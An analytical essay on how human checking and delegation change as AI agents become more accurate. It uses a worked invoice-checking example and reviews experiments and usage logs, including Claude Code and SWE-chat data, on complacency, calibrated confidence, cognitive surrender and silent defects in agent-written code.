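Ruth may stop checking because she has worked out that it isn't worth the effort, even if she is neither bored nor distracted. On the earlier figures, where a $2 check finds 60% of errors that cost $100 each, the firm gains from checking whenever the agent gets more than about 3.3% of invoices wrong. But Ruth is the one who makes the effort, and she may feel only a fifth of the firm's loss, through an awkward conversation with her boss. A missed error then costs her the equivalent of $20, so checking is worth her effort only if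 the agent gets more than 16.7% of invoices wrong. At any error rate between those two figures, Ruth has good reason to stop checking even though the firm would gain if she continued.

This gap can make a better agent more expensive. Here are the firm's costs for 100 invoices:

| Agent's error rate | Does Ruth check? | Uncaught errors | Losses from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
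| 17% | Yes | 6.8 | $680 | $200 | $880 |
| 10% | No | 10 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2% | No | 2 | $200 | $0 | $200 |

The firm does worse with the agent that gets 10% of invoices wrong than with the one that gets 17% wrong, because the 10% agent is just accurate enough for Ruth to stop reading the invoices. If the agent improves further and its error rate falls below 8.8%, it costs the firm less unchecked than the 17% agent does with Ruth checking everything.

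Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans analysed a related problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation chooses whether a person or an AI system has the final say. The AI's choices fit the organisation's interests better, but the person can learn useful things about the options if she makes the effort. She has little reason to do so if the AI is likely to decide well without her. An organisation that wants this effort is therefore more willing to let her decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. It may even adopt a biased AI.

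The model shows that such a choice can make sense, but it doesn't show that firms often face it. The choice makes sense only if the person knows or can find out something that the AI doesn't, and the organisation has no cheaper way to motivate her. Ruth's organisation might have a cheaper way. If she felt slightly more than a third of each loss instead of a fifth, she would check the 10% agent's work too, and the total would fall from $1,000 to $600.

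Holding the person who checks a system's output responsible for more of the loss helps only if that person can find the errors. Otherwise they end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone", a phrase The Straits Times quotes to describe people who take the blame when a complex system fails. Gaube and colleagues similarly criticize oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

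Using a worse system to keep people alert causes other problems. Bainbridge considered a crude version of this idea, making the computer fail more often so that operators had something to notice, but rejected it because they would stop trusting the computer. She also cited a study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

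### Telling efficiency from complacency

Supporters of the first view can still reply that if Ruth stops reading the $50 invoices and spends the morning chasing customers who haven't paid, the firm may be better off even though a few more errors get through. One has to look at how people cut back on checking to tell whether they are being efficient or complacent.

Someone who cuts back efficiently keeps checking where an error would be expensive. With a 2% error rate and the same $2 check, an invoice is worth reading if a mistake on it would cost more than about $167. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to about $667. At either rate, Ruth should still open an invoice on which the firm could lose $5,000, and she should check more closely when the agent starts a new kind of work. If she approves large and small invoices alike without checking them, she has probably just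 stopped paying attention.

Whether checking less is efficient also depends on what people do with the attention they save. In the 1992 experiment, the people with constant automation missed more faults but were not significantly better at steering or managing fuel. They apparently gained nothing from monitoring less, which is hard to call efficient, although the experiment could have missed a small gain in a group of that size. They also did not fully recover when the automation stopped working and close attention would have helped.

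The efficiency argument also has the weakness of assuming that Ruth knows roughly how often the agent is wrong. If errors are silent, she learns about them mainly by checking. Suppose the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong and she reads all of them, catching 60% of the errors. She finds six mistakes per hundred invoices processed. If she gets busy and reads only one invoice in ten, she will find about six per thousand processed. Unless she accounts for reading less, the agent will seem to make a tenth as many mistakes as before, and she will feel justified in reading even less.

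## The view that trust follows other signals than accuracy

The first two views assume that Ruth has a fair idea of how accurate her agent is. According to the third view, she often doesn't. Her trust depends instead on how confident the agent sounds, a mistake she happens to remember, how well it did some other job, and what she thought of AI before she started using it. She may therefore rely too little on an agent that has become very good, or too much on one that is poor at the current task. If this is right, a more accurate agent won't necessarily make her reliance more appropriate.

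### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, which they called algorithm aversion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern as people giving up simple tools after even minor mistakes and judging them more harshly than they would a human adviser.

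By contrast, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore on algorithm appreciation, the finding that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. The two findings are compatible if people trust algorithms until they see one fail. Trust would then depend on the errors people happen to see, which can be a poor guide to how many errors the algorithm makes.

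Anthis and colleagues list other influences from earlier studies. These include whether a task seems objective or subjective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether they have heard it described as a novice or an expert, none of which changes how often the algorithm is right.

### What a good record is worth

Anthis and colleagues tested how an AI tool's record affects what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, along with a summary of the results. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with their own prompts, earning $0.50 for each success.

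The bidding rule gave participants a reason to bid what they thought an attempt was worth. A computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the random price instead of their bid. Someone who expects to succeed 80% of the time, and doesn't mind the effort or the risk, should bid $0.40.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if the record is taken at face value |
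|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid more for the better tool, but not much more. On average, they bid 18 cents below face value for the most accurate tool and 4 cents below for the least accurate. Participants may have doubted that they could write good prompts, but this would have lowered all the bids in proportion. Bids should still have fallen by about 44% when the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, but they fell by 22%. However, ten diagrams are a small sample, so it was reasonable for participants to give some weight to their existing views of AI.

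People can also misread a stated accuracy, as they did in the earlier deception-detection experiment, where a figure of 50% led to more trust than no figure. A figure may also have little effect because people don't want to act on it. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes an experiment in which Riccardo Loconte and colleagues told 373 people that an AI lie detector was either 54% or 89% accurate. Each person then judged ten short statements with its help. People followed the more accurate detector more often, but the more confident it was in a particular judgement, the more they departed from it. According to the article's headline, they resisted because they were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. If so, they may have understood the accuracy figures correctly.

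Even so, telling people a system's true accuracy can protect them from a bad one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. When they got advice from a poor AI system without knowing its accuracy, they did worse than they would have done alone, but they recovered once they learned how accurate it was. Advice from a good system helped whether or not they knew its accuracy.

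### How sure the system sounds

Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles using AI advice with confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, while badly calibrated ones improved it by 2%, which is not clearly different from zero. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence, and a low score could lead them to reject correct advice.

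Well-calibrated confidence scores aren't always the most useful ones. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI counterintuitively enhances human decision making and performance* reports research in which people tended to ignore well-calibrated advice when it sounded equivocal, even when the AI's confidence was better founded than their own. They made better decisions when the advice matched their own skewed sense of confidence. These results can be reconciled, because exaggerated scores can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Exaggeration then mostly pushes people towards good advice, though it does harm when the system gives very high scores to wrong answers.

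Whether people think advice comes from AI or from humans can matter too. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but there was no such link with trust in humans among those who thought it came from humans. This is a correlation, so some other trait of people who view AI positively could explain it.

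### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave studied what happens when a fluent assistant is wrong. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. In three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, participants solved seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

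Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

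The 79.8% overstates how much reasoning people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, so some participants would have made the same mistake without it. The gap between 45.8% and 31.5% accuracy is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. Consulting it was not obviously foolish, because it was right about half the time, slightly more often than people were alone. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with access to it got about 51% right.

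In the third experiment, some participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among those who had neither pay nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

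The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than the rise in rejections:

| | Without pay and feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback helped people at least as much on the puzzle they solved alone as on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. So even with pay and feedback, people still did about 19 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. The gap in performance between when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong barely changed, from 38 points to 36.

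These experiments show that, within a single session, a confident explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer almost as easily as a right one. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls them "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. They don't show that people are insensitive to a system's overall accuracy, because every participant who had access to a chatbot used one that was wrong about half the time.

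### A good record at the wrong task

AI systems are also uneven in their abilities. Anthis and colleagues note that they can summarise vast amounts of text yet miscount the letters in a common word. Researchers call this a jagged frontier because what a system can and can't do does not match what people find easy or hard.

One normal way of judging people is unreliable when applied to AI. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind it. If someone succeeds at a hard task, we infer that they have a lot of ability and will probably manage easier ones, and if they fail at an easy task, we expect them to fail at harder ones too. This reasoning would work well for hiring a bookkeeper, but an AI agent that reconciles six months of accounts in a minute may still put a figure in the wrong box on a simple form.

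In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. They gave 240 US adults three tasks in random order, with ten trials of each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

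Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task gave an estimate three to four points higher at the start of the next, before they had seen the AI attempt it. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation gave starting estimates about eight points higher. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more, and those who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

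Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one task is probably somewhat more likely to be good at another, and the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately. Carry-over would be irrational only if it were excessive, and how much is excessive depends on how much the accuracy of real systems varies between tasks.

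A mistaken starting estimate does more harm if people are slow to correct it. On average, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the firmness of their opinions implied they should. The researchers worked out how firmly each participant held their opinion by asking how one right or wrong answer would change it. Suppose Ruth thinks the agent has a 60% chance of getting a tax form right, and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had already seen ten forms, six of them correct. After one more success, her estimate should rise to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. After a failure, it should fall to 6 out of 11, or about 55%.

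This result is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to a few errors. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and may help to explain the difference. It found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while those that did moved almost as far as the calculation implied. People may have rounded small changes to zero, so some opinions may have changed even when the estimates didn't. A change was more likely when the feedback was further from what the person expected. If Ruth is 95% sure of the agent, an error would surprise her far more than another correct invoice. Her trust might therefore stay the same for weeks and then drop suddenly after a mistake.

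The carry-over of trust from one task to another affects total harm because it changes which tasks people hand over. Suppose an AI agent handles 100 invoices a month for Ruth and gets 10 of them wrong. After an upgrade, it gets only 2 wrong. Ruth is impressed and also gives it 40 tax and payroll forms a month, of which it gets 30%, or 12, wrong. The agent hasn't become worse at any task, but it now makes 14 errors a month instead of 10, and its overall error rate is still 10%. Its supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement on invoices even though Ruth's total errors have risen.

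People don't seem to mind uneven performance in itself. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at simple diagrams seems unpredictable. But average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on simple diagrams did reduce how useful people expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams.

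In this experiment, however, the pattern was easy to see, since the errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of abilities once they understand it, just as they rely on a calculator that can't hold a conversation. But Ruth can't tell from the invoices how the agent will do on payroll.

### Where reliance does follow accuracy

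Accuracy affects trust and reliance on average, as Yin and colleagues found in large experiments on speed dating, so the strongest form of this view is wrong. People also bid more for the diagram tool when it made fewer errors. In the three-task experiment, people delegated more on the travel and picture tasks than on the grammar task, where the AI was usually wrong, but the tasks also differed in how well people thought they could do them alone.

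But people in these experiments had unusually good information, because they saw either the correct answer after every trial or a summary of the tool's record. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as much wrong advice when they were paid and told their results. Without such help, they could judge an answer by little except how plausible it sounded. The third view is therefore most convincing where people rarely find out whether the system was right.

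Ruth finds out about only some of the agent's errors. If it forgets to pay a supplier, the supplier will ring within the month, but nobody rings when it records a cost against the wrong building site. If an upgrade fixes only the missed payments, the calls will stop, and she will probably start to trust the agent's bookkeeping more as well, although it is no better.

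## What makes people delegate more in real use

The logs of coding agents record what programmers delegate and when they step in. These logs show delegation rising. This may be because the agents have become more accurate, their users have become more experienced, or the products have changed in ways that make it easier or safer to let an agent run.

On the first view, people delegate more because agents become more accurate, so better agents should account for much of the rise in delegation. But if Ruth lets her agent do more mainly because an update halved the number of questions it asks her, she would have done the same with an agent that was no more accurate than before.

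### What happens as users gain experience

The most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code edits a programmer's files and runs commands. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval roughly 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

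Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users see each action in advance and can refuse it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but people also interrupt for other reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. So the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it appears.

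The auto-approval figures don't prove that experience changes people, either. They cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged almost five a day. Few people use a tool that heavily unless they like it. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 turn on full auto-approval on the first day while the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share of users with full auto-approval will rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

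Even the users who did change may have been responding to more than experience. Their later sessions often used newer models and a newer version of the product. Anthropic also acknowledges that, because Claude Code starts everyone on manual approval, some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted all along.

### Whether better models explain the rise

Anthropic used the length of turns to study how delegation changed as models improved. The median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas jumps would be expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic infers that heavy users were probably also building trust and trying more ambitious work while the product improved.

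The inference is reasonable but not very strong. People may need weeks of use to notice that a model has improved, and Lee and See's review found that trust can lag behind better performance, so the response to a sudden improvement could look smooth. Turn length is also a mixed measure, because a better model can lengthen turns but can also shorten them by finishing the same work faster.

After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that the user base, which doubled by mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If so, the length of the longest turns can change a good deal with who uses the agent and for what, even if the models stay the same.

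Records from inside Anthropic fit the first view better. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 20% to 40% would justify much less freedom than a rise from 45% to 90%. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and a session may look more successful in the transcript because the user objects less. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions over those four months.

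Interventions fell inside the company while interruptions rose among experienced customers. These findings are compatible because interventions were measured per session and interruptions per turn. A programmer who gives 20 short instructions in a session and interrupts 5% of the turns interrupts once. If she later gives 10 longer instructions per session and interrupts 9% of the turns, she interrupts an average of 0.9 times.

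Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time. Anthropic warns that these numbers aren't directly comparable, since one measures a person's working time and the other the agent's running time. People also have a simpler reason for caution, since few would hand over a job that the agent fails half the time unless its failures were easy to spot. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and the head of Microsoft make similar claims about unused capability. All three companies sell AI, so they gain when customers delegate more.

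### Harder tasks and more expert users

Anthropic's API lets firms' own software send work to Claude. Anthropic estimated how often a person was involved in the tool calls made this way, each of which is a single action that an agent takes with a tool. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

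People are involved in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks than on simple ones, so supervision can decline overall without any user becoming more trusting. If calls were split evenly between simple and complex tasks, people would be involved in 77% of them. If the complex share grew to 80%, their involvement would fall to 71%, even if everyone supervised each kind of task exactly as before.

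The mix of tasks people delegate changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Running and configuring software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled, to about 20%.

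In the same analysis, Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So delegation mostly meant letting the agent choose how to do a job that the person had defined. Ruth delegates in a similar way when she decides which suppliers to pay this week and leaves the agent to match their invoices to orders. These are averages for the whole period, so we can't tell from them whether people began to hand over more of the planning.

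People who knew more about a task got Claude Code to do more work per instruction. It took about 10 actions per instruction on average, but about five in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not time spent using Claude Code. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That is about 40% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the work experts do and the models they use, although expertise may also lead people to take on bigger jobs.

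Experts also have better reason to delegate. Novices' sessions ended in success, backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The same model is in effect more accurate for someone who can say precisely what she wants. If Ruth learns over a year to brief her agent well, its work will improve and she may reasonably hand over more, even if its supplier never changes it. However, Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their instructions and whether they corrected it, so the ratings depend on how a session went and on what the user already knew.

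### Products that make mistakes cheaper

Developers say they want control as well as accuracy before they delegate more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked them what would lead them to grant a coding agent more autonomy. Reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it, came up in 66% of the answers, and being able to limit, observe or undo the agent's actions came up in 59%. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

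Features like these reduce expected harm without reducing the agent's error rate. For example, a container isolates the space where a coding agent works. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that this makes full autonomy less risky. People who delegate more after such a change may be acting sensibly, even though the agent is no more accurate.

Awkward controls can also hide how much people want to delegate. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers and found that the level of oversight they preferred changed over time, and that adjusting an agent's autonomy frustrated them. Fixed permission settings don't accommodate preferences that vary by task. Some of the auto-approval in the logs may therefore come from people who want the agent to ask about a few things but find it easier to turn off every prompt.

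### Logs from outside the company

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from researchers who don't sell the agent. It covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. The share of sessions in which agents wrote practically all of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted 55 minutes or more, somewhat longer than in Anthropic's figures for the previous winter.

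Developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over time, although Anthropic found that interruptions become more common with experience. New people kept joining the dataset, which could have held the average down while individual users interrupted more.

The agents may have improved over the same months. Developers kept 44.3% of all the agents' code in their finished work in the data released in April, and 59.4% in the September data. This increase could come from better code or from less demanding developers. Baumann and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their finding that developers kept a larger share of the agent's output in sessions where it wrote all the code.

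The group of people also changed between the two releases. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Developers who abandoned an agent's work entirely often left no log, and about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The dataset is good evidence that early adopters handed over more of their coding during 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from better agents.

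### More use, less stated trust

Surveys cover more people than these logs do, and they show developers' use of AI tools rising between 2024 and 2025 while their trust fell. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Tech Brew (2025). So growing trust can't be the main reason use grew that year.

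Later adopters may be more sceptical than early ones, which would lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind. People who use AI more also see more of its mistakes, especially if they give it harder work. Some people use AI because they feel they have to. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), software engineer Marc Backes says his manager isn't pushing him to use AI, but "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind."

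Trust may still help explain why some people use AI more than others. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Trust may lead people to use AI more often, or frequent use may build trust. The people who trust AI least may also have stopped using it daily.

We can't tell from the 2026 Stack Overflow survey whether the gap has kept widening. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 65.9% of those who answered the question used coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. These trust figures can't be compared with the earlier ones, which concerned trust in accuracy generally. The figures on use aren't comparable with earlier years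 either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. In every year, the respondents were volunteers, many of whom came from Stack Overflow's own website and mailing list.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asks developers which tasks they would leave to AI. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) gives the results:

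| Task | Would leave it to AI, spring 2025 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Reviewing code | 33% | 43% |

In 2025, most developers wanted to keep writing application logic themselves, which is the code that decides what a program does. Willingness to delegate code review rose least, so developers have been slower to give up checking code than writing it. These answers, like those of the students who watched videos in Milan, express willingness, but developers also report delegating a lot in practice. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), more than half of working developers who use coding agents had done over 60% of the previous month's tasks with the agents' help.

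The same JetBrains survey suggests that experience in a profession can make people delegate less. Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. This fits the older finding that people who are more confident in themselves rely less on automation. The experienced developers may also be judging fairly, since their own code is probably better than newer developers' code.

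### An experiment that would isolate accuracy

To isolate the effect of accuracy on delegation, researchers could plant errors in a single agent's work and randomly assign people to see 10% or 2% of its tasks go wrong, keeping the interface, speed and default settings the same. Comparing an old model with a new one wouldn't be enough, because the new one may also be faster, sound more confident or ask fewer questions. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters came fairly close, but it measured effort and the accuracy of people's decisions, not how much work they chose to delegate.

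Everyone would have to choose from the same pool of tasks. Otherwise people with the better agent might give it harder work, and its error rate would rise towards the other agent's. The researchers would count the tasks that people handed over and note when they turned off the approval prompts. Questions about trust would be useful only as a supplement to these measures.

To compare the effects of accuracy and product design, half of each group could start with approval prompts switched on and half with them off. If people handed over 15 more tasks out of 100 when the agent was more accurate, but only 3 more when the prompts started switched off, accuracy would be the larger influence, at least for error rates as far apart as 10% and 2%. Recruiting both newcomers and experienced users would show whether experience makes people more responsive to accuracy or more relaxed regardless of accuracy.

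The experiment would need to run for weeks or months. If one agent were right 96% of the time and another 98%, Ruth would see about four errors in 100 invoices from the first and two from the second, provided she noticed every one. The better agent would make at least as many errors as the worse one about a quarter of the time, just by chance. A one-hour experiment could easily show no effect from such an improvement, even if people do respond to it over a year.

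Anthropic could use data it already has to follow the same accounts over time, which would remove the effect of people dropping out. It could also compare people who reached their 50th session in October with people who reached theirs in January. Both groups would have the same amount of experience, so any difference in how much they delegated would come from the models, the product or the kind of people joining. To isolate the model's effect, Anthropic could give a new model to a random half of its users a few weeks early, without telling them or changing anything else.

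## Whether checking falls faster than errors do

On the second view, Ruth will catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as it improves. This may not leave the firm worse off, because the agent will also make fewer errors. The firm loses only if the share she misses rises faster than the agent's error rate falls.

### How far the catch rate has to fall

The share of tasks that end in an uncaught error is:

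uncaught errors per task = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A more accurate agent does worse per task only if this product rises. When the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong and Ruth catches 60% of those errors, 4% of invoices go out wrong. Any agent with an error rate below 4% therefore does better per task even if nobody ever checks its work. Between 4% and 10%, the result depends on how much less Ruth catches:

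| New error rate | The new agent does worse per task if Ruth catches less than |
|---|---|
| 8% | 50% |
| 6% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% |
| Below 4% | Impossible |

Small improvements are therefore riskier than large ones. If the error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, the firm is worse off if Ruth's catch rate drops by more than ten points. If it falls to 2%, the firm is better off even if she stops checking entirely.

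The limit depends on how well she used to check, so complacency can do the most harm where people used to check well. If she had caught 90% of the errors, only 1% of invoices would have gone out wrong, and the agent's error rate would have to fall below 1% before she could stop checking without more wrong invoices going out.

These error rates are per task, so total errors can still rise with volume. An unchecked agent with a 2% error rate lets through half as many errors per invoice as the old arrangement, but the total rises if Ruth gives it more than twice as many invoices as before. The comparison also assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones and that an uncaught error does as much harm as it did before.

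Ruth's catch rate can also fall even if she checks just as carefully. Suppose that of the ten errors in every 100 invoices, six are obvious and she always spots them, while four are silent and she always misses them. An update then removes five of the obvious errors. The error rate halves to 5% and her catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, but four errors still get through, as before. The firm gains only the time she used to spend correcting the other five. How much a better agent helps therefore depends partly on how many silent errors it still makes and how well people find them.

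### Programmers and silent errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people find silent errors in a coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards, including one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

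In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and had a visible defect on the third, in varying order. Code with a silent defect passed a set of automatic checks, while code with a visible defect failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

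Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had found the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

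In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look again. But they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

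Between the rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they interpreted what they found better and probably targeted their checks better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues used the visible failures to examine how long a warning keeps people alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have made people relax, but the researchers call this result only suggestive because the 11 cases came from six people. The size of the drop is also doubtful, because participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, and if the warning had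 merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, so alertness may fade quickly, but chance probably exaggerated the drop.

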